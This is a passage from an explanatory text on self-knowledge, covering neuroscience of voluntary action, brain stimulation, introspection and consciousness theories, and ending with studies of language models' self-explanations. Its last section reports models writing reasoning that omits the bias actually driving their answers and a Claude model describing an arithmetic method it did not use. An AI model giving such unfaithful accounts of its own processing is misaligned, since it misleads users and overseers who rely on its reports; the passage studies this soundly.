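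*Action fluency and conscious intention* lists four features that help make an action voluntary. One is that the action serves a goal or responds to reasons. Participants in Libet's task had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so the nurse's decision to change hospitals may have had little in common with their movements.

### Noise that looks like preparation

The readiness potential may not be a sign of preparation at all. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that random fluctuations in brain activity largely determine when people move in Libet's task. In their model, a quantity *x* represents how close the motor system is to moving, and changes in small steps:

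*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + (*I* − *kx*(*t*))Δ*t* + noise.

Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving that comes from having agreed to do the task, and *k* is a leak that pulls *x* back down. Without noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*. If the threshold for moving is a little above that level, the person moves when noise carries *x* across it.

This can produce a readiness potential because researchers include only stretches of recording that end in a movement. Suppose a weather station records wind speed, and someone averages the minutes before each moment when it first exceeds 60 kilometres an hour. Because wind speed usually changes gradually, the average will rise smoothly towards 60, even though nothing was preparing a gust. At other times, the wind will often have risen in the same way and then dropped again.

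Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people. They fitted the model to how long people waited before moving, and with the same settings it reproduced the shape of the readiness potential in the 14 people who showed one. They also interrupted the task with clicks at random times and asked people to press a button as fast as possible after each one. If activity constantly drifts towards and away from the threshold, people should respond faster to clicks that come when it is close. The fastest third of responses did follow a stronger build-up than the slowest third, and the difference was present during the half-second before the click. Because the clicks were unpredictable, people could not have been preparing for them. The researchers also excluded trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway.

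If the model is right, the decision to move comes when *x* crosses the threshold, perhaps 150 milliseconds before the movement. The people in this experiment reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before they moved, so their reports may have been fairly accurate. But Schurger and colleagues say only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity. In later recordings, brain signals became more alike from trial to trial before people acted on their own initiative than before they responded to a cue. The accumulator model can reproduce this if its noise decreases before the action, which would be a kind of preparation.

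Noise could also affect how people explain ordinary choices. Schurger and colleagues suggest that when someone is both somewhat hungry and somewhat thirsty, random fluctuations may tip her towards the muffin or the coffee. If she takes the coffee and says "I was thirsty", she has named a real influence, but she was about equally hungry. Her thirst explains why she considered the coffee, and the fluctuation explains why she chose it over the muffin. People rarely say "it could have gone either way", though that is all they could report about such a fluctuation.

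### Predicting which button someone will press

Libet's students always made the same movement, so the recordings could not show whether early activity favoured one option over another. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon and colleagues (2008) gave people two buttons, one for each hand, and told them to press either whenever they felt the urge. A new letter appeared on a screen every half-second, and people reported which one they had seen when they decided. A scanner recorded changes in blood flow throughout the brain. People pressed a button about 22 seconds into each trial on average, and reported making nearly 89% of their decisions in the second before the press.

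The researchers then used decoding, in which a computer program learned from scans labelled with the button the person had pressed. It learned which local patterns of activity tended to go with left and which with right, and the researchers tested it on scans it had not learned from. Patterns in two regions predicted the choice several seconds before the person reported deciding: the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and an area around the precuneus, towards the back. Those in the frontopolar cortex predicted it seven seconds before. Changes in blood flow lag behind the activity of neurons, so Soon and colleagues estimated that the true lead was up to ten seconds.

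The predictions were weak. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Soon and colleagues plot the accuracy for these two regions on a scale that ends at 60%. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes*, give a figure of 60% for a later experiment by Soon's team, in which people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, and describe the accuracy for button presses as similar. A choice between two equally likely buttons carries one bit of information. A program that is right 60% of the time, whichever button someone presses, supplies

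1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits,

or about 3% of what there is to know about the choice.

The 60% accuracy could arise in different ways. Everyone might develop a slight bias towards one button several seconds before choosing. Alternatively, as *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* suggests, 20% of people might have unconsciously planned their choice while the rest did not. If the program were always right about the planners and guessed for everyone else, its accuracy would be 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 60%. The average therefore doesn't show whether early activity influenced any particular choice.

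Lages and colleagues suspect the program may have used patterns in the sequence of choices. People who try to be random tend to switch too often. If they switch buttons 60% of the time, anyone who knows the last press can predict the next with 60% accuracy, and a brain region that stores the last press would contain the same information. Soon and colleagues say they made sure nothing carried over from one trial to the next. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the task with a more powerful scanner. This doesn't remove the worry, because people may produce the same sequences when they repeat the task.

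Soon and colleagues also ran a version in which people had to choose at a set time. The frontopolar cortex again carried information about the choice, but while people were consciously making it, so activity there does not show that a decision is unconscious. In a press release reprinted by Medical Xpress (2008), the team said it did not know where the final decision is made, or whether people can still reverse a decision that these regions have prepared.

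### What a decoder can and cannot show

A successful decoder shows that a brain region contains information about something, but not that the rest of the brain uses it. Suppose a decoder can predict each job's salary from the nurse's brain activity. That activity could come from reading the offers, even if she then chose based on the length of the drive. Similarly, some transistors in the microprocessor study tracked a pixel's brightness without directly setting it.

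Inferring a person's mental state from activity in a brain region, which neuroscientists call reverse inference, is an even weaker argument. Suppose a region is active in 80% of decisions in which pay matters and 40% of decisions in which it does not. If pay matters in half of all decisions, activity in the region raises the probability that it mattered in this one from 50% to 67%. If pay matters in only a tenth of decisions, the probability rises from 10% to 18%. Most brain regions take part in many activities, so they are often active without the mental state in question, and researchers rarely know how common that state is among the decisions they are studying.

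Decoders improve on this because researchers can measure their error rates. But a decoder can only output the categories it was trained on. A decoder trained to distinguish decisions about pay from decisions about distance will label the nurse's decision as one or the other, even if she went because of the manager's laugh.

Decoding inner speech comes closer to what people draw on when they explain themselves. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford University recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people with severe speech impairments, and decoded sentences that the participants imagined saying. When participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the researchers could also detect some of the number words, although nobody had told the participants to count in words. The method is still far from transcribing whatever someone is thinking.

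A perfect transcript of the nurse's inner speech would let researchers test her explanation without relying on her memory, though even that would not show whether the words influenced her choice. If she later reported thoughts that were not in the transcript, she would have been mistaken about what she had said to herself. The transcript would also bear on Carruthers's theory, which predicts that her explanation will tend to follow her inner speech even when that speech misrepresents what caused her choice.

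### Currents that produce urges and movements

When experimenters stimulate the brain, they know one cause of what follows because they supply it. Surgeons sometimes keep a patient awake during a brain operation and stimulate the brain's exposed surface to find areas they should not damage. The patient can describe what happens.

In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven such patients. A current in the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. A current in the same region on the left side made them want to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, though their muscles showed no activity. Discover's *Found a part of the brain that makes you want to move* reports that one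 patient, a man of 76, replied that he hadn't moved but had "a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth". Another, a man of 42, exclaimed that his hand had moved.

Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, had the opposite effect. Patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied having moved. One possible explanation is that people are normally aware of what they intend and expect to do rather than of the movement itself. National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* describes the parietal cortex as predicting what an action will feel like. In *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness* (2010), Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu argue that people are not aware of any of a movement's details as long as it achieves its goal. A stimulated movement has no intended goal, so the patients may have had nothing to compare it with.

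The patients' reports clearly depended on the current, but it is harder to tell whether they were grounded. If the parietal current created a real intention and the patient reported it because it was there, his report was grounded. But the current may have created only the impression of an intention, in which case the report was false and produced from outside. It could also have produced an intention and, separately, a report of one, which would be causal bypassing. Real intentions tend to lead to movements, but the patients did not move even when the current was strong enough to convince them they had.

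In 1991 Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, in patients with epilepsy. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports that a weak current gave patients an urge to move a particular body part, and that a stronger current at the same point made the corresponding muscles contract. It concludes that the urge reflects real preparation to move, not merely a late display of a decision already made elsewhere in the brain. That is plausible, but a stronger current also spreads further, so the urge and the movement may have come from different neurons.

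*Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* reports two experiments in which patients performed a hand movement during surgery. In the first they said aloud how it was going, and in the second they described it afterwards. When researchers stimulated either the premotor cortex or the main area for touch, the hand stopped. Patients noticed the interruption when the current was in the touch area, but not when it was in the premotor cortex. The stopping can't explain this difference, since the hand stopped in both cases. This is good evidence that accurate reports about one's own movement depend on the premotor cortex or something connected to it.

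The patients said that they wanted to move, had moved or were still moving. None of these reports was a self-explanation, and the researchers did not study what the patients thought had caused these experiences.

### Explaining a movement or a laugh

In a case that the neuroscientist José Delgado described in 1969, brain stimulation made a patient turn their head and move slowly to one side, as if looking for something. The patient considered the movement spontaneous and always gave a reason for it, such as looking for slippers or having heard a noise. Delgado could not tell whether the current had caused a movement that the patient then justified, or had caused a hallucination that made the patient look around. If the patient had hallucinated a noise, "I heard a noise" was an accurate explanation of the movement, even though the noise was not real.

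The same difficulty arises in a better-known case, which Fried and colleagues reported in 1998. A 16-year-old girl had electrodes on her brain so that doctors could locate the source of her seizures. When the doctors stimulated a small spot near the supplementary motor area, she smiled, and with a stronger current she laughed. She also felt amused. Each time they asked why she was laughing, she credited whatever was in front of her or what she was doing. Once she said it was a picture of a horse, and another time she said the people standing around her were so funny.

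Her answers changed with the scene while the cause of her laughter stayed the same, which is the pattern that a charge of confabulation requires. Yet the current may have made the horse look funny to her. In that case, she was right that she was laughing because the horse seemed funny, and wrong only in thinking that she would have found it funny without the current. Bortolotti similarly suggests that a pair of stockings felt softer to the shoppers because of where it lay. The researchers could have distinguished the two possibilities by asking her to rate how funny various pictures were, with and without the current. If the current raised her ratings only after she had explained her laughter, her finding the horse funny would look more like a result of the explanation than a cause of her laughter.

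The case involves only one patient. Like the split-brain patient who chose the shovel, she could not detect the real cause of her behavior, because people cannot feel electrical currents in the frontal lobe. We can conclude that she gave an explanation without knowing the cause, but not that she would have been wrong about why she laughed at a joke.

Magnetic stimulation works through the skull, so researchers can use it on healthy volunteers. In experiments around 1990, magnetic pulses over the motor areas appeared to bias which hand people chose to move, although the choices still felt free to them. Later attempts failed to reproduce the effect, so the finding is not a sound basis for claims about how people experience their choices.

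In decoded neurofeedback, people produce the target activity themselves. In 2011 Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues recorded patterns in the visual cortex while people looked at lines tilted at three different angles. On later days the researchers showed them a disc instead and asked them to make it grow by somehow regulating activity at the back of the brain. The more closely the activity resembled the pattern for one of the three angles, the bigger the disc became and the more money they earned. People learned to produce the pattern, and afterwards they were better at recognising lines at that angle. But when they described how they had tried to enlarge the disc, nobody mentioned tilted lines. When asked to guess which of the three angles the disc had depended on, they did no better than chance.

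These people may have been right about what they were trying to do. A man who says he imagined playing tennis may have done so, but reward could have strengthened the useful pattern whenever it happened to appear, regardless of what he imagined. He would then be right about his effort but wrong to think it made the disc grow. The pattern may also have been too faint to notice, unlike the considerations in a choice between jobs.

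### Testing whether explanations follow reasons

People reported different things in these studies, which limits what each study can show about grounding. Bypassing is a concern only when the report is true.

| Study | What people reported | Did the report depend on the activity in question? | Did the study rule out bypassing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libet and colleagues; Soon and colleagues | When they decided | Not tested, because nobody altered the activity | No |
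| Desmurget and colleagues, parietal cortex | That they wanted to move | Yes | No |
| Interrupted hand movements | Whether the hand was moving | Yes, in the premotor cortex | Partly, through the control area |
| Stimulated laughter | Why they laughed | The laugh did, but the reason given followed the scene | Not applicable if the reason was false |
| Decoded neurofeedback | How they enlarged the disc | No sign that it did | Not applicable |

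To test an explanation like the nurse's, researchers would have to change how much one consideration influences a choice, then see whether the explanation changes too. Some people with severe epilepsy spend days in hospital with electrodes in their brains and volunteer for experiments during their stay. Researchers could ask such a patient to pick one job from each of hundreds of pairs, with the jobs differing in pay and length of drive. They would estimate from her choices how much weight she gives to each, then look for a site in her brain where electrical stimulation changes the weight of pay but not of the drive. They would have to find this site without using her explanations, because otherwise the test would be circular. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex has already changed monkeys' choices between drinks, but monkeys can't explain their choices.

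After finding a site, the researchers would stimulate it on a random half of the trials without telling her which. After each choice, she would say how much pay had mattered. Suppose pay and drive each normally have a weight of 1, and stimulation raises the weight of pay to 2.

| Offer | Without the current | With the current |
|---|---|---|
| A is 3 points better on pay, B is 4 points better on the drive | Chooses B, by 4 to 3 | Chooses A, by 6 to 4 |
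| A is 3 points better on pay and 4 points better on the drive | Chooses A, with pay supplying 3 of 7 points | Chooses A, with pay supplying 6 of 10 points |

If she rates pay as more influential in the first row when the current is on, she may only have noticed that she took the better-paid job. The second row is a better test because she chooses A either way, so neither she nor an observer can infer anything from the choice. Yet pay accounts for 43% of A's advantage without the current and 60% with it. If her ratings of pay rise here too, she has some source of information other than the offers and her own choices.

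That source might still be the current. It could make her think of money, and she might report that thought even if it had no effect on her decision. To check for this, the researchers could switch the current on only after she has chosen, just before they ask. If her answer changes in the same way, the current is acting on the explanation directly. They could also make use of variation in the current's effect. If recordings showed how much the weight of pay had changed on each trial, her ratings should follow that change and not merely the presence of the current. This is like keeping the friend's remark at the quiz the same while varying how much it sways people.

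The recordings might also help test Rolls's prediction that people explain a choice more accurately when the reasoning system made it. He suggests that chance partly determines which system decides, so the accuracy of the patient's explanations should vary even when the offers are identical. Researchers would again have to identify the relevant trials without relying on what she said.

If the current changed her choices but not her explanations, people might still know why they choose in ordinary cases, because a monitor that registers ordinary changes in the weight of pay might miss an artificial one. The researchers would therefore also need to change the weight by ordinary means, for instance by having her read about an unexpected bill. She could guess the bill's effect, so they would again have to look at offers where the bill made no difference to her choice and compare her ratings with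 those of observers who had also read about it.

The experiment would be hard to run. Doctors place electrodes where they expect seizures to start, so few patients will have one in a suitable place. A person who has to explain hundreds of choices may start repeating a stock answer. A current strong enough to change how much pay influences her choices may also change her mood or attention.

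## Reports about conscious experience

When a patient rates how much pay affected her choice, researchers can compare her rating with a weight they have estimated from hundreds of choices. If she says that the current made her arm tingle, they have no such figure to compare with her report. They can record her brain activity or watch whether she rubs her arm, but they know what these signs mean only because other people who showed the same signs said what they felt. Even sceptics about self-explanation, such as Nisbett, Wilson and Carruthers, mostly trust reports of sensations like this one.

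Patients with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but when researchers ask them to guess what is there, they do better than chance, sometimes much better. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, distinguish two measures of awareness. One is whether people can correctly identify an object's features, and the other is whether they think they saw it. A patient who says "I saw nothing" is wrong by the first measure but can't be wrong by the second, which is simply his own opinion, and neither measure can serve as an independent check on his report.

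### What to do with a report

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a neutral way to handle such reports, which he called heterophenomenology. Researchers record what people say about their experience and treat it as something to explain, without assuming it is true. An anthropologist can similarly describe a village's beliefs about a forest god without deciding whether the god exists. If the nurse says she pictures her old ward in vivid colour, researchers have to explain why she thinks so. She may have a vivid image, or something else may lead her to judge that she has one.

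Critics object to this method for opposite reasons. Some say that the nurse's experience needs explaining as well as her belief about it. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, argue that Dennett gives people unchallengeable authority about their own experience, although they can misinterpret even how it appears to them.

In 2008 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that people are often badly wrong about their current experience. Many people think, for example, that they see everything in front of them clearly. But people who stare straight ahead while a friend moves a playing card in from the side usually can't name the card until it is close to the centre of their view. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), the philosopher David Chalmers defends the reality of experience but agrees that its apparent detail across the whole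 visual field is an illusion.

Strictly, the card shows what she can identify, not what her experience is like. But if she called the edge of her vision clear before the test and now says it was blurred all along, at least one of these reports is wrong. Researchers can therefore find errors by looking for contradictions, although a contradiction doesn't show which report to reject.

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt thinks people report their experience much more accurately when they describe particular moments instead of generalising. He gives them a beeper that sounds at random times. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer soon goes through the notes with them. Someone who believes she always thinks in words may find hardly any words in her samples. Under Ericsson and Simon's model, reports are also more reliable when the delay is brief and the questions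 are specific. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel once interviewed the same woman about her samples and still disagreed about how far to believe her.

A decoder like the one Kunz and colleagues built might eventually check whether someone silently said "I'm late" when the beeper sounded, but not what it was like to think those words.

### Trained description and the swapped photographs

In the 1990s the neuroscientist Francisco Varela proposed training people to describe their experience and using the descriptions alongside brain recordings, an approach he called neurophenomenology. For example, if people waiting for a signal learn to distinguish calm readiness from anxious waiting, researchers can check whether their brain activity differs between the two instead of averaging all the trials. The descriptions would be useful here even if they were incomplete. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On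 the possibility and reality of introspection*, accept that one person's report may be flawed if researchers take it as a complete and objective account of a cognitive process. They think sceptics and defenders of introspection disagree partly because they expect different things from it.

Petitmengin and colleagues tested whether an expert interviewer could help untrained people describe how they had made a choice. They repeated the card trick with 30 students, using the photographs of women's faces from the 2006 experiment. The experimenter swapped the photographs after three of each student's choices. In two of these cases, he handed over the wrong photograph and asked for reasons in the usual way. In the other, he left the photograph face down for 17 to 45 minutes while he interviewed the student.

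He began by asking the student to go back in memory to the moment of choosing, hear the question again and see the two faces. He then asked what the student had looked at first, what came next, and how the student knew the decision was made. He never asked "why", because the team thinks the word invites justifications. Whenever the student drifted into generalities, he brought the conversation back to that one choice. At the end, the student turned the photograph over.

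| | Ordinary question | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped trials | 48 | 25 |
| Detected on seeing the photograph | 10% | 32% |
| Identified only later | 23% | 48% |
| Never detected | 67% | 20% |

The difference is large, and the long delay should have made the swaps harder to detect. But most of the detections came after the experiment, when the team asked about oddities or explained the trick. The study's methods section also gives slightly lower counts of 46 and 24 trials.

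The interviewer knew which photographs he had swapped. The team replies that the transcripts show no hints about the faces, and that he was supposed to help people remember. But someone who didn't know what was on the hidden card could have conducted the interview. The interview also always followed a swapped choice, so the study can't show how often half an hour of questions would make people doubt a photograph they really had chosen.

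A more basic problem is that students can detect a swap by remembering which face they chose, even if they don't remember how they chose it. The students described their choices in far more detail in the interviews, using about 2,900 words on average compared with 208. Some said they had laid one face over the other in their minds like tracing paper, and others said they had imagined saying hello to the woman. Petitmengin and colleagues attribute the better detection to repeatedly recalling the faces and the moment of choice, and the extra detail to the number of questions. They conclude that the descriptions rested on reliable memories. But a student who remembered the right face could still invent a story about laying one face over the other when asked repeatedly how she had compared them.

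One result supports the students' descriptions. Choices they described as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, and those they described as difficult had taken 4.5 seconds. The team also suggests comparing people's accounts of where they looked with recordings of their eye movements, which would be a good test of part of the description. Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but the two groups disagree about whether people can become aware of it with help.

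### Explaining why people find experience puzzling

Researchers can't confirm from eye movements that choosing a face felt like anything. The hard problem of consciousness, as Chalmers calls it, is to explain why brain processes come with experience at all. He contrasts it with "easy" problems, such as explaining how people learn or speak, which researchers can in principle solve by finding a mechanism that performs these functions.

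People also say that consciousness is hard to explain, that it doesn't seem physical, or that someone else's green might look like their red. These remarks are behaviour, so explaining them is one of the easy problems. Chalmers calls this the meta-problem, the problem of explaining why people think that consciousness poses a problem. He wants an answer in "topic-neutral" terms, which do not mention consciousness. An answer that people call experience mysterious because they notice that it is mysterious would not qualify, even if that were true.

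Nobody knows how many people share these intuitions, and some philosophers reject all of them. Chalmers assumes they are widespread but says researchers have done little to check.

The brain's model of itself is a natural place to look for the source of intuitions that experience is mysterious, since any intelligent system would benefit from keeping track of its own states. But a self-model alone can't explain these intuitions, because people can report believing that Canberra is in Australia without finding the belief mysterious. An explanation must also cover what is special about the way the brain represents experience. Chalmers suspects that the self-model represents people as directly related to simple qualities such as redness and leaves out the underlying mechanisms.

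He suggests testing such ideas by building systems based on them. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a simple program that produced statements resembling some human reports about consciousness. Hardly anyone would think the program was conscious, so such statements are weak evidence that a machine has experiences.

The meta-problem also provides a test for theories of consciousness. If consciousness is real and some mechanism is its basis, that mechanism should help explain what people say about consciousness. Integrated information theory, for example, identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system integrates information. But the theory implies that a simulation of a person could have no integrated information and still make all the same reports. Chalmers thinks this gives some reason to doubt the theory, because integration seems to play no essential role in the reports.

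### The attention schema

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's proposed mechanism starts from the principle that people can't claim anything unless their brains contain information to that effect (*A conceptual framework for consciousness*, 2022). Having an experience is therefore not enough to report it. As Graziano (2024) points out in *Illusionism Big and Small*, blood flows through the brain in a complicated pattern that nobody can report, because the brain does not supply that information to the systems responsible for speech.

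Suppose someone is looking at a red apple. Signals in her brain compete, and those about the apple win, so they have more influence on what she remembers and does. Graziano and Webb call this process attention. It enables her to say "There is a red apple", but not "I am aware of a red apple". For that, her brain needs a model of the apple, herself and her attention to it. The part that represents her attention is the attention schema.

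The schema leaves out the competing signals, just as the brain's model of the arm leaves out most of the muscles. It depicts attention as something inside her, without physical parts, that takes hold of the apple and lets her act on it. She concludes from this information that she has a non-physical awareness of the apple. On this theory, she is describing a real process through a simplified model, much as people see white light as pure although it is a mixture of wavelengths.

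Graziano and Webb argue that the brain has such a model because a controller works better with a model of what it controls. The model can also be wrong, as when someone still feels an amputated arm. The theory therefore predicts that people can sometimes attend to a thing without being aware of it, and that they will then control their attention less well. For example, if a faint flash draws someone's attention but she says she didn't see it, she should find it harder to ignore than a flash she reports seeing. In their review, Graziano and Webb find considerable evidence that attention and awareness can separate, and some studies in which people control their attention less well when this happens.

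Modelling also suggests that an attention schema would be useful. In earlier work, simulated agents needed a built-in schema to learn to control their attention. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) concludes that a system learns a schema for itself when it needs one to control its attention.

These findings support the claim that a model of attention helps the brain control attention. The theory also claims that this model makes people say they have experiences. This second claim is much harder to establish. People's reports of awareness usually track their attention, but they may equally track something that normally accompanies it. One candidate is the global workspace, a proposed system that makes selected information available throughout the brain. Graziano (2024) outlines a version of his theory in which the brain models this workspace instead of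 attention, and suggests that the two versions may describe the same underlying process.

It is also unclear why a simplified model of attention should make awareness seem so mysterious. The brain's model of the arm is simplified too, yet few people think their arms are non-physical. Graziano and Webb answer that attention has no colour, sharp edges or precise location for the model to include, so the model depicts something intangible but powerful. This may explain why people think awareness is non-physical, but it is less clear why they also think no account of the brain could explain it.

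### Does explaining the report undermine it?

Suppose Graziano or someone else fully explains why people say they have experiences, and the explanation never mentions experience. Chalmers sets out an argument that this would discredit their beliefs:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
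3. Therefore, our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Some people argue the same way about religion. If psychology can explain why people believe in gods whether or not any exist, they say, the belief is not evidence for gods.

The argument depends on what "independent" means. A physicist could explain why the nurse believes there is a table in front of her by describing particles and light, without using the word "table". This wouldn't cast doubt on her belief, because some of those particles make up the table. An explanation can include a thing without naming it. To undermine reports of experience, an explanation would have to show that experience neither causes nor makes up any part of the process that produces them.

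Chalmers thinks that consciousness may carry out that process even though a topic-neutral explanation doesn't mention it, just as neurons carry out a computation in the brain that we can describe without mentioning neurons. In that case, reports of experience could be grounded. But Chalmers admits that if something without consciousness could carry out the same process and produce the same reports, it would seem an uncomfortable coincidence that ours are true. Some philosophers reply that nothing except consciousness could play exactly that causal role.

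Another reply is that people are directly acquainted with their experience, so their beliefs about it don't need the right causes. *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) also treats acquaintance as the key to consciousness, but concedes that it is unclear how acquaintance can supply data for a theory of experience. Acquaintance might justify a private belief, but researchers still need to know why the spoken report follows from it.

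In its strong form, illusionism holds that nobody has conscious experience in the sense that creates the hard problem, and that people merely judge that they do. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) asks what could justify still believing in consciousness after someone has explained away all the intuitions in its favour. He thinks a realist would need an extravagant metaphysical theory to answer.

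Graziano is more cautious. He doubts that evolution would have shaped brains to model something that does not exist, and prefers to call consciousness a caricature of a real process. But Chalmers argues that this kind of compromise doesn't remove the hard problem, because if there is anything it is like to see the apple, someone still has to explain why, however badly people describe it.

Realists mainly reply that people feel pain, and that this is more certain than any argument for illusionism. Illusionists answer that their theory predicts this conviction. Heterophenomenology starts from the judgement that one is in pain, but realists say their evidence is the pain itself. Graziano regards "I know it because I can feel it" as circular, since the feeling is what is in dispute. Chalmers does not consider strong illusionism incoherent, because a false judgement need not itself be an experience,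 but he thinks it is obviously false. Neither side can persuade the other with a new observation, because they disagree about what has been observed.

A third view is that experience is part of the mechanism. Feeling pain might be a certain brain process, which causes people to say that they are in pain. Explaining the report in terms of that process would then not discredit it, just as explaining a table in terms of particles does not show that there is no table. Graziano asks how a feeling, once the brain has produced it, could affect neurons and so cause a report. On this view, it can do so because the feeling is itself neural activity.

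If experiences are brain processes, people would still be wrong to think that experience is non-physical. Supporters of this view usually say that we can't discover the identity just by thinking about the concepts, as nobody could have worked out from the concept of water that it is H₂O. Chalmers objects that this leaves the gap between brain processes and experience unexplained. *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* replies that he relies too heavily on a gap between concepts, and that this kind of physicalism offers a natural solution to the meta-problem.

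### What an experiment could settle

Suppose researchers learn to disrupt the attention schema for a few seconds without affecting attention itself. They show a woman an apple. She identifies it correctly when they make her guess, but she says she was not aware of it, and she has trouble moving her attention away. Graziano's theory would have passed a demanding test, because the researchers would have changed her reports of awareness by changing the schema. They could use other stimulation to check that they had not simply disrupted her speech or confidence.

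Every position in the dispute could accept this result.

| If experience is | Did she experience the apple during the disruption? |
|---|---|
| An illusion, in the strong sense | No, and she never had experiences before it either |
| Attention itself | Yes, but she could not tell that she did |
| The brain's model of attention | No, because the model was not working |
| Something real that the brain's mechanisms do not fully explain | Possibly, since Chalmers is inclined to think that experience can exist without a model of it |

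When the disruption ended, the researchers could ask her what those few seconds had been like. She might say that she had seen the apple all along, or that there had been nothing there. Either answer would be another report, and the restored schema would have helped produce it.

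## Self-explanations of language models checked against their internals

Researchers routinely make changes to language models comparable to switching off a person's attention schema for a few seconds, which nobody can do. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an artificial neural network that continues a text one word or part of a word at a time. Training adjusts its weights, often billions of numbers that determine how it responds. As the model processes a text, it computes other numbers, called activations, in one layer after another, and the last layer determines what comes next. Anyone with full access to the network can read or change every weight and activation, though they still have to work out what the numbers mean. They can also copy the network and start each copy from the same state, which nobody can do with the nurse.

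Language models explain themselves as readily as people do. They learned from human writing, which is full of people giving reasons, so a fluent explanation is no evidence that a model has information about itself. The experiments below test whether a model's statements about itself depend on what happens inside it, not whether it has experiences.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues deliberately influenced language models' answers, much as Nisbett and Wilson had done with people. They gave the models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote step-by-step reasoning for it without mentioning the pattern. Researchers can ask a model the same questions with and without the pattern and see which answers change, which they can't do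 in experiments on people.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features computed the approximate sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from texts about arithmetic and learned to add separately. But "How did you do that?" can also be a request for a method, and the schoolbook method justifies the answer.

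### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two OpenAI models preferences that no text describes, so that the models could not copy their explanations from human writing. The researchers made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in size, ceiling height and three other attributes. A random number from −100 to 100 determined how much he valued each attribute, so he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices, without showing the models the numbers.

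The researchers estimated each model's weights from new choices, as in the human studies. These estimates correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices and infer the answer from them, the researchers asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models' reports correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from their choices. Reports from the original models, which had not learned these preferences, correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same weights, so general beliefs about flats can't explain the result.

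Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes, though those people had no such training. The training also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This last result is harder to interpret because, when the weights are not random, a general idea of what Jean Valjean is like could produce both the choices and the reports.

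Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may have given a model two separate tendencies, one to choose low ceilings and one to describe Macbeth as liking them, which would be causal bypassing.

### When the text gives the answer away

Researchers have also asked models about their activations directly. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues divided sentences into two groups by the activations each sentence produced in a model. They showed the model some sentences labelled by group and asked it to label new ones. It did well, apparently by reading its own activations.

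*Can LLMs Introspect?* applied what amounts to an observer control, using a simple classifier that received only the network's initial numerical representation of each word, before any layer had processed the sentence. This classifier matched or beat the model, so the sentences themselves contained enough information to predict the labels. In another version, the labels came from a measure trained to detect whether a sentence described something unethical. When the researchers shuffled the ethical labels before training the measure, the resulting groups no longer reflected the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy dropped to about what it would get by always giving the more common label.

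A model that solves the original task may therefore just be sorting sentences by topic or tone. To test for access to internal states, researchers need to change a state in a way that cannot be inferred from the text.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, does this by concept injection. To find the activations that represent bread, for example, he asks a model to tell him about bread and records its activations just before it answers. He subtracts the average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern specific to bread. Then, in a new conversation that does not mention bread, he adds this pattern to the activations in one layer. In symbols, the altered activations are

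*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *h* is the normal activations, *v* is the pattern for bread and *α* is the strength of the injection.

The test depends on the question as well as the injection. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about", as such answers usually do, and then write "love" because of the push, without having detected anything about its own state. Lindsey therefore told the models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they detected one, since a push towards a word such as "bread" should not by itself make a model say yes.

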